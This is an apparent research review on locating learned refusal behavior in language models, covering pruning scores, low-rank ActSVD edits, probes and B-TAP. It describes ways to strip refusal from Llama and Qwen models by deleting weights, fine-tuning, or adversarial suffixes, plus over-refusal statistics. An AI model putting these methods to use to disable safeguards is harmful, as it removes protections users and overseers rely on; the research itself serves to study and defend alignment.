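# Locating learned safety behavior in a language model's weights and in its activations

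## Weights, activations and what safety training changes

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests. The training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, but doesn't determine in advance which ones will produce the new behavior. To localize that behavior, researchers look for a small part of the model on which refusal depends and test a candidate by changing it. Some researchers search the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and others search the activations, which are vectors that the model computes anew for each input.

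### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Writing x for the vector at one token position, and leaving out some normalization, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give a layer as two additions:

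x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies x̃ by an input matrix, passes each number in the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outcome by an output matrix. Each intermediate unit is a neuron. The neuron's row in the input matrix determines which vectors activate it, and its column in the output matrix determines what it adds to the residual stream. In the usual shorthand, input matrices "read" from the stream and output matrices "write" to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

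Each of these matrices, W, multiplies a vector x. W is the same whether the user wants a cake recipe or a phishing email, but x differs. An edit to W therefore affects every later conversation, while an edit to x affects only the run in which it is made. The effect of a weight still depends on x, because the entry of W in row i and column j multiplies the j-th number in x and contributes nothing when that number is zero. How much a weight matters for refusal therefore depends on the set of prompts considered, so methods that search the weights need example data.

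The residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers who study activations therefore usually look for directions in the stream instead of single coordinates.

### How training produces refusal

Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a base model, which mostly continues whatever it receives. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning. They supply a prompt x with a suitable response y and adjust the weights to lower

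−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the model's surprise at each token of the response given everything before it. For safety, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal.

Preference training supplies two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *How to train your model organism* (2026) contrasts with supervised fine-tuning, raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Its loss for a single pair is

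−log σ( β [ log p(chosen)/p₀(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ] ),

where p₀ is the model's probability before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

The refusals used in safety training often come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each harmful prompt. When the samples include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, they form a pair, with the refusal as the chosen response and the unsafe answer as the rejected one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals the model produced under a system prompt, and adopts the latter. The training data also includes harmless prompts. Without them, the safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* would pair short requests almost only with refusals, and the model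 could learn to refuse short requests.

Safety data is a small share of the fine-tuning data. In the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version of Olmo 3, whose training recipe is public, safety datasets supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts, according to the counts in *Olmo 3* (2025).

The training method probably matters too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models with supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO, a preference method. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 65.5% as a base model, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after ORPO. Both methods also made it refuse more harmless prompts that merely look harmful, from 6.0% for the base model to 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after ORPO. The ORPO run used a different, smaller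 dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

Safety training seems to teach a model to refuse harmful prompts more than to recognize them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. They fitted probes, linear classifiers that predict from an activation whether a prompt is harmful. The probes already worked on the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve them. The researchers also measured how much more each layer's attention and MLP outputs push the model toward refusing words over compliant ones on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This effect grew for MLPs in all 18 pairs and for attention in 12. The main comparison measured base and post-trained models at different input positions, which might have exaggerated the contrast, but the MLP increase persisted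 in all six pairs retested on identical inputs.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using geometry. The mechanism that triggers refusal had only a weak precursor before post-training. The precursor's cosine similarity to the finished version was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is about twice the value in a matched null comparison.

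Refusal is the best-studied safety behavior, but not the only one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. After a supervised stage, reinforcement learning rewards each answer with h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a refusal gets more if it offers a safe alternative. A model trained this way may answer a question about a dangerous topic in general terms where an older model would have refused. Finding where a model represents refusal would not necessarily explain that behavior.

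### Measuring refusal and utility

The standard measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The term is used even when no one is attacking the model. Utility is the model's performance on ordinary tasks. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which looks for refusal in the weights, measures utility as mean accuracy on six standard tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. Such tests could miss damage to longer written answers.

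String matching is a simple but unreliable way to identify refusals. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. By this measure, the attack success rate would be close to 100% for a model too damaged to write sentences, and also for one that lectured the user without using any of those phrases. An answer that apologized and then complied would count as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a second model that classifies whether each answer is harmful.

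Counting refusal phrases and scoring harm can give very different results. After one fine-tuning run in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 94% of answers to harmful prompts lacked a refusal phrase, but a judge model gave them a mean harm score of only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Judge models make errors. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used two judges from different model families to sort answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after light fine-tuning and 93.3% after heavier fine-tuning. No person checked the labels, and both judges could have made the same mistakes.

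### Fine-tuning after safety training

Companies and hobbyists routinely train a finished chat model further, to fit it to a task. They can update every weight, or they can use LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to cut the cost. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of that number. Their product BA has rank at most 16, so its outputs span at most 16 independent directions. Despite its low rank, BA can still change every weight in W₀.

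Research on locating refusal grew largely out of the observation that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the data was not designed to be harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular datasets of this kind: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

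| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on a small set of explicitly harmful examples did far more damage, taking the two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. To explain the damage from harmless data, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training or that training toward helpfulness might conflict with it, but they tested neither explanation.

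Newer models show the same weakness, though not uniformly. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138 runs, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Medical exam questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, mostly had little effect on refusal, though GSM8K weakened it in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed could shift compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

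Other groups report different results for the same model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, whereas Cao and colleagues found that refusal persisted. Wang and colleagues trained the model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and measured a mean harm score of 1.13 out of 5 on one benchmark, close to its score before training. The studies differ in data, training settings and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues argue that the topic of the data matters less than whether training pushes the model to answer requests it would have refused.

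Because so little training can undo refusal, Wei and colleagues thought it might depend on a small part of the model. If only a few weights are used for safety and nothing else, they would be easy to disturb.

### Projection and the singular value decomposition

The search for such a part repeatedly uses two ideas from linear algebra. Projection splits a vector x into a piece along a chosen direction and a piece perpendicular to it. For a direction u of length 1, the piece along u is u(uᵀx), where the number uᵀx measures how far x extends in that direction. For example, if u points right on a sheet of paper, the vector (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4). The projection of x onto several perpendicular directions of length 1 is UUᵀx, where the columns of the matrix U are those directions. All linear combinations of those directions form a subspace.

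The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly. In two dimensions, the vectors of length 1 form a circle, which a matrix turns into an ellipse. The SVD gives the directions of the ellipse's axes, their half-lengths (the singular values), and the input directions that land on each axis. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, the ellipse's half-lengths are 3 and 0.5. Dropping the short axis flattens the ellipse to a line and leaves a rank-1 matrix whose output differs from the original's by at most 0.5 for any input of length 1.

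The size of that loss in practice depends on the inputs. If the input vectors are close to (0.1, 4), the outputs are close to (0.3, 2), and most of the output lies along the "minor" axis. Wei and colleagues therefore decompose a matrix's outputs on chosen data instead of the matrix alone.

### What a localization claim requires

To test whether refusal depends on a particular set of weights or a particular direction in the activations, researchers usually start with necessity. They remove that part and check whether the model stops refusing. To test sufficiency, they add the part and check whether the model refuses when it otherwise would not. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests in 13 chat models. Removing one direction from the activations reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A comparable sufficiency test for weights would be to copy only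 the weight changes identified as responsible for refusal into the base model and check whether it begins to refuse.

Neither test rules out that the part has many functions. For example, a model that can no longer understand a request will not refuse it. The claim therefore also requires evidence of selectivity, which Wei and colleagues define as a large effect on safety data with a small effect on utility data.

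The effect must also be larger than a control's, because deleting enough weights of any kind will eventually disturb refusal. A random part of the same size can serve as the control, but a closer match can reveal more. Weng and colleagues compared the MLPs' push toward refusal words with their push toward 16 matched sets of unrelated words. The ratio was 1.10 in base models, which is almost no preference, and 4.20 after post-training.

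Cao and colleagues needed a control to distinguish changes related to safety from the general effects of fine-tuning. They fitted one probe for harmfulness and another for request length on each original model, then applied both unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer, the length probe kept a median 58% of its separating power in models with weakened refusal and 72% in the rest, so fine-tuning evidently disturbs activations at that position in general. The harmfulness probe kept 38% and 87%, and this much wider gap between the two groups is the part that concerns safety. However, a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and an intervention is needed to establish whether the model uses it.

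Some researchers look for safety behavior in a model's weights, ranking them with scores from pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can spare. Others look for a refusal direction in its activations. Both approaches start from the same trained behavior but may not find the same structure, so the first question is whether they do. The next questions are how well each approach predicts which models will lose their safety under later fine-tuning, and what each implies for training a model whose refusals survive fine-tuning.

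## Finding safety-critical weights by pruning and low-rank attribution

To prune a network, engineers score each weight by how much removing it would hurt the model's performance, then set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Wei and colleagues used the same scores to look for safety-critical weights. They scored the weights on refusals and again on ordinary instructions, then deleted those that mattered much more for the refusals. If the model stops refusing but keeps its general ability, the deleted weights were safety-critical. They also searched for safety-critical low-rank components of each weight matrix.

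They tested Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat because both had public weights and extensive safety training. Meta released both models in 2023, and they are small and weak by today's standards, but the scoring methods still appear in work from 2026.

### The two datasets

The safety dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals. The requests come from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. Wei and colleagues reserved 100 of these for testing, prompted Llama2-7B-chat with the other 420, and kept the refusals, which gave 7,220 pairs. A second version of the dataset keeps only the opening judgement of each answer, such as an apology. Both versions gave similar results when used to find safety-critical weights, so much of what the method finds may concern how a refusal begins.

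The utility dataset contains 45,874 instruction-answer pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca, with safety-related examples filtered out. Each scoring run samples 128 pairs from one dataset.

AdvBench is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts. So the 100 test prompts probably resemble the 420 search prompts more than harmful requests from another source would.

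### Scoring a single weight

The most direct way to score a weight is to delete it, run the model on the dataset and measure how much the loss changes. The loss is L = −log p(response | prompt), which is higher when the model assigns the refusal a lower probability. Scoring every weight in a 7-billion-weight model this way would take about 7 billion runs.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, found a shortcut, which they designed for pruning image classifiers before training. They imagine a switch on each weight, set to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone, and ask how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move. The answer is the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and a single forward and backward pass gives this for every weight at once. The SNIP score of the weight in row i and column j of a matrix W is

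I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over the dataset of | Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ |.

For example, suppose a weight is −0.5 and its loss gradient is 0.4. Setting the weight to zero raises it by 0.5, so the loss should rise by about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) did the same for attention heads and calls this step crucial, because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. With refusals that the model wrote itself, the cancellation would be almost complete. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so the gradient of log p, averaged over responses sampled from the model, is exactly zero.

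Taking absolute values also discards the sign. A high score means that deleting the weight should change the probability of the refusal, but that probability could increase or decrease. Some weights with high safety scores may therefore make refusal less likely.

SNIP is also a first-order approximation. It estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero from the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and training has reached w = 1. The slope there is zero, so the score is zero, yet deleting the weight raises the loss by 1. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which derives a similar score for attention heads, has a separate quadratic term for the change that the slope misses. Redundancy causes another error. If either of two weights is enough to trigger a refusal, deleting one changes little and both get low scores, although deleting both would have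 a large effect.

Scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out that removing one attention head shifts the gradients and activations of the rest. Wei and colleagues partly address this by pruning one transformer layer at a time and recomputing its outputs before pruning the next.

Their other score, Wanda, needs no gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the size of a weight by the size of the input it receives:

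I(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

X is a matrix of inputs to W, with one column per token, and Xⱼ is its j-th row. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of that row's squared entries. Removing Wᵢⱼ changes the i-th output at each token by Wᵢⱼ times the j-th input, so the score is exactly the size of that change over the whole dataset. The score is only approximate when several weights are removed together, because their effects can add up or cancel.

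The inputs matter because large language models have a few activation coordinates about 100 times larger than typical ones, and a small weight on one of these can have a large effect. When Sun and colleagues used the formula to choose half the weights to delete in the layers they pruned in Llama-2-7B, mean accuracy on seven tests fell from 59.7% to 56.2%. Choosing the weights by size alone lowered it to 51.1%. Wei and colleagues used the same formula but computed ‖Xⱼ‖ only over tokens in the response, because they wanted to know what produces the refusal.

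Wanda measures how much the output of one matrix changes, but later layers might not use that output. SNIP estimates the effect on the refusal itself, but relies on a linear approximation. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so Wei and colleagues used it in their main experiments on separating safety from utility.

### Subtracting the weights that utility needs

A weight with a high safety score may simply be important for everything. To refuse a request, a model must first understand it and then write a grammatical reply, and the weights that make this possible will score highly on refusals too. Wei and colleagues therefore compute every score twice, once per dataset, and take a set difference:

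S(p, q) = Sₛ(q) − Sᵤ(p)

Sₛ(q) is the set of weights whose safety scores are in the top q% of their row, and Sᵤ(p) is the set whose utility scores are in the top p%. The minus sign removes from the first set any weight that is also in the second. Each weight is ranked only against others in its row, which feed the same output, because Sun and colleagues found this works better for language models than ranking a whole layer together.

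The invented example below applies the Wanda score to one row of six weights.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Input size, safety data | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Safety score** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Input size, utility data | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Utility score** | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

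With a cutoff of the top third, the safety set is {w₁, w₂} and the utility set is {w₁, w₃}, so only w₂ is in the safety set but not the utility set. It is one of the smallest weights in the row, but its input is large when the model refuses and close to zero otherwise. Deleting w₂ changes the output by 3.0 on the safety data and by 0.2 on the utility data. Deleting w₁ as well would do more harm to utility than to safety.

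The result depends on the cutoff. If each set contains the top half of the weights, the safety set gains w₄ and the utility set gains w₅, so the difference grows to {w₂, w₄}. Wei and colleagues tried many pairs of cutoffs and reported the best ones. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) also combines Wanda scores with set difference to look for safety-specific weights.

### ActSVD

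A weight matrix can be divided into low-rank pieces as well as single weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA changes a matrix by adding a low-rank piece, so Wei and colleagues also asked whether refusal depends on such a piece. Their method, ActSVD, applies the singular value decomposition to a matrix's outputs.

Let W have d_out rows and d_in columns, and let X hold its inputs at n response tokens, one per column. The product WX then holds the outputs. Keeping the r largest singular values gives

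WX ≈ U S Vᵀ.

The r columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the output space, ordered by how much of the output lies along them. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure those amounts, and V describes how each direction's share is spread over the tokens. Projecting W onto the leading directions gives a simpler matrix:

Ŵ = UUᵀW

No other matrix of rank r or less reproduces the original outputs WX more closely than Ŵ, measured by the sum of squared errors. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, because ŴX equals USVᵀ, the best rank-r approximation to WX.

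Wei and colleagues run this once on each dataset, which gives a projection Πᵤ = UᵤUᵤᵀ onto the leading utility directions and a projection Πₛ = UₛUₛᵀ onto the leading safety directions. If W has rank R, then Πᵤ keeps R − rᵤ directions and Πₛ keeps R − rₛ, so rᵤ and rₛ count the directions that each projection drops. The part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Reading from right to left, W produces an output, Πₛ keeps what lies along the safety directions, and I − Πᵤ takes out whatever lies along the utility directions. The edited matrix is W − ΔW. The rank of ΔW is at most the smaller of rᵤ and R − rₛ, so the edit has the same form as a LoRA update.

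In two dimensions, suppose that the leading utility direction is (1, 0) and the leading safety direction is (0.8, 0.6). Then

(I − Πᵤ)Πₛ = [ 0, 0 ; 0.48, 0.36 ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. An output of (4, 3), which lies exactly along the safety direction, loses (0, 3) and becomes (4, 0). The part it had in common with the utility direction survives.

However, an output of (5, 0), which lies entirely along the utility direction, also changes, losing (0, 2.4) to become (5, −2.4). In general, the edit preserves every output's component along the utility directions, but it can add an error perpendicular to them when the safety and utility directions are not at right angles. Utility is therefore not guaranteed to survive the edit and has to be measured afterward.

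*LSSF* (2026), a later method for safety alignment, adapts ActSVD by rescaling the outputs before decomposing them.

### What happened when the parts were removed

Wei and colleagues report that about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, account for safety, and that removing them raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to over 90% while leaving utility largely unaffected. Their detailed results support these claims better for weights than for ranks.

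The table shows selected results. "Ordinary" ASR is measured with the model's normal prompt format and a system prompt. "Repeated" ASR is measured without the system prompt, by sampling five answers to each request and counting the attack as successful if any answer lacks a refusal phrase. Accuracy is the mean over six multiple-choice tests. The intact 7B model has an ordinary ASR of 0 and an accuracy of 0.58.

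| Model | Part removed | Ordinary ASR | Repeated ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | Rank at most 6 of 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 13B | Rank at most 120 of 5,120 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 13B | Rank at most 120 of 5,120, chosen differently | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

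Deleting 2.41% of the weights nearly eliminates refusal in the 7B model, but it also lowers accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The edited model has therefore lost about a third of its margin over guessing.

In the 7B model, low-rank removal separates safety from accuracy more cleanly. Accuracy doesn't fall, though the ordinary ASR reaches only 0.71. In the 13B model, raising the ASR conflicts more sharply with preserving accuracy. The ordinary ASR either stays around 0.3 to 0.4 or reaches 0.91 while accuracy drops to 0.52.

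Without the separation step, the method picks out weights that are necessary for refusal but also for nearly everything else the model does. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores, by either SNIP or Wanda, removed refusal from the 7B model but also cut its accuracy to about 0.35. Removing the most important safety direction from each matrix had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 0.38. Both accuracies are about chance level, so the models lost their general competence along with their refusals.

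Wei and colleagues also deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores to check that the scores are informative. The 7B model's accuracy stayed above 0.5, and the model became slightly harder to break by repeated sampling. Deleting 10% of the weights at random was enough to push accuracy below 0.5. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores again improved safety slightly, up to a point, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores made the model less safe. Wanda may therefore be the less reliable guide to safety.

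### How far to trust the success rates

The high repeated-sampling figures partly reflect the number of attempts. If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A 36% success rate per answer therefore gives 89% over five. Most of the figures in the table's fourth column could come from a model that still refuses more than half the time.

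A different adversarial test, which appends strings optimized with other researchers' methods to defeat refusal in 7B models, gives stronger evidence of fragility. The strings had no effect on the intact 13B model, but they worked on 92% of the requests after 0.93% of its weights were removed, while accuracy stayed at 0.60. Removing a few weights can evidently weaken safety in ways that ordinary prompts barely reveal.

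All these figures depend on string matching. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers to adversarial prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of attack methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39.

The problem also affects Llama 2 on plain requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave the unmodified 7B chat model 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording, 100 times each. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, but a judge model that also scored whether the answers were specific and convincing found at least one for only half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

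Pruning could easily produce more such answers, so the true rates of harmful compliance after weight removal are probably lower than those in the table. This is less of a concern for the low-rank result in the 7B model because the model's accuracy did not fall, though multiple-choice tests could miss damage to its writing.

The results probably also look better than they should, because the tables list the best settings from a large search, and those settings were chosen using the same 100 test prompts that were used to measure the reported success rates.

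It is also unclear how far the results extend to other models. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 family and note that models with different safety training might behave differently. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, computed the same scores on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they measured whether different datasets select the same weights, and found only partial overlap. Even in Llama 2, freezing the high-scoring weights did little to stop later fine-tuning from undoing refusal, so fine-tuning can evidently remove safety behavior by changing other weights.

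### Overlap in attention and MLP layers

A matrix should be easier to edit selectively if safety and utility depend on different weights within it. Wei and colleagues measured the overlap in two ways in the 7B model. For single weights, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both top sets divided by the number in at least one. In the six-weight example above, one weight is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the index is 1/3.

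For low-rank pieces they compared the leading directions themselves:

φ = ‖UᵤᵀUₛ‖² / (the smaller number of directions)

The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every utility direction and every safety direction. The ratio is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the two directions in the ActSVD example, it is 0.8² = 0.64.

On both measures, safety and utility overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training increased the MLPs' push toward refusal more consistently than attention's. Attention could still matter just as much for refusal, since a matrix can be essential to both safety and utility.

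Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, offer a way to reconcile the two. An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, each of which gathers different information from earlier tokens. They replaced the attention weights in Llama-2-7b-chat with those of the base model and left the other weights unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model, yet disabling certain heads in the chat model made it far less safe. Perhaps pretraining already produces heads that detect harmful content, and safety training mainly changes how the other layers respond to it.

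### Why probes chose worse weights

Wei and colleagues compared their method with a standard activation-based way to find important parts of a model. They recorded the output of every attention head on 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions and trained a linear probe on each head to tell the two kinds apart. In the 7B model, about half of the 1,024 probes had accuracy above 0.95, and the worst had 0.78. In the 13B model, the worst of 1,600 probes had 0.74.

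They then pruned the attention heads whose probes best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. At every level of general accuracy, this produced a lower attack success rate (ASR) than deleting weights by set difference. Refusal evidently does not depend selectively on these heads.

A later layer may not use everything a probe can find. Suppose a harmful prompt sets two coordinates of an activation, a and b, to 1, and a harmless prompt sets both to 0. The next layer reads a but has a weight of zero on b. A probe on b has perfect accuracy, but deleting the weights that write b has no effect on the model's answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, such unused information can be left over from earlier processing.

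Probes can recover information that a trained network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 83% accuracy, the same as in models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to about 61% in the same type of model when the researchers started from random vectors instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of the language model BERT. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

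The same gap appears in a more recent chat model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in this model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

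In the Llama 2 comparison, the probe scores were also too close together to rank the heads well. The validation set held about 240 prompts, so an accuracy of 0.96 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Around 500 heads scored above 0.95, so much of their order would have been due to chance. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, so a probe could have separated them by topic or style.

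The comparison is also not entirely even, because pruning by probe score removes whole attention heads, while set difference removes individual weights from all layers and keeps those needed for utility. Wei and colleagues conclude that localizing safety requires separating it from utility, working with units smaller than heads, and taking a closer look at MLPs.

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the problem lay more in the probe score than in the choice of heads as units. They ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat by how much disabling each one changed the model's final-layer activations on harmful prompts. Disabling three heads, about 0.018% of the model's weights, gave an ASR of 0.72 with little loss on general tests. They list an ASR of 0.73 for ActSVD, which changed about 5% of the weights.

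Their result depends heavily on how they disabled the heads. When they made the selected heads attend equally to all earlier tokens, the attack success rate rose by more than 0.6 on average. When they instead shrank the heads' outputs to almost nothing, it rose by at most 0.03. Ranking heads by the second method also gave a largely different top ten. An intervention shows more than a probe does, but it identifies only the parts that matter under that particular intervention.

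## Separating the weights that refuse from the weights that produce harmful answers

Wei and colleagues looked for the weights a model needs in order to refuse. But a model that has stopped refusing is dangerous only if it can still write a harmful answer, and that ability may depend on different weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches for those weights with a method called B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning). B-TAP reuses the SNIP score and the set difference, but scores weights on harmful answers instead of refusals and keeps the sign of the score.

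### Why the sign matters

With its sign kept, the SNIP estimate of how deleting a weight w changes the loss on an answer is

−w × ∂L/∂w.

If this number is positive, deleting the weight should make the answer less likely, so the weight supports the answer. If it is negative, deleting the weight should make the answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues omit the minus sign and look for negative scores, which is equivalent. The example below uses two invented weights and one harmful answer.

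| | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Predicted change in loss | Probability of the harmful answer after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.82 times the original |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.22 times the original |

The unsigned score is 0.2 for both weights, so a method that used it would delete both, and the predicted effects would cancel. B-TAP deletes only w₁.

B-TAP then averages the signed scores over many harmful answers. A weight that supports half of them and opposes the other half averages near zero, so the method favors weights that push in the same direction on most harmful requests. For harmless tasks, B-TAP uses absolute values instead, to protect any weight whose removal would disturb the model's answers in either direction.

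Signed scores cancel out when the model wrote the answers itself (see the previous section). B-TAP largely avoids this because its harmful answers come from a copy of the model with refusal disabled, and the original model would seldom write them. When Orgad and colleagues applied the signed score to refusals, deleting the selected weights did not properly remove refusal, possibly because the scores cancelled out.

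### Removing the ability to answer

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers scored weights on 412 AdvBench requests with harmful answers and on 412 harmless examples from Alpaca. They used another 100 AdvBench requests to choose how many weights to delete, then tested the models on five categories of HEx-PHI, a separate list: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. Testing on separate prompts gives a fairer estimate than that of Wei and colleagues, who tuned and tested on the same 100 prompts.

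They graded the answers with the StrongREJECT classifier, developed by Souly and colleagues. It gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a specific answer that fully complies. Unlike string matching, it doesn't count gibberish as a success.

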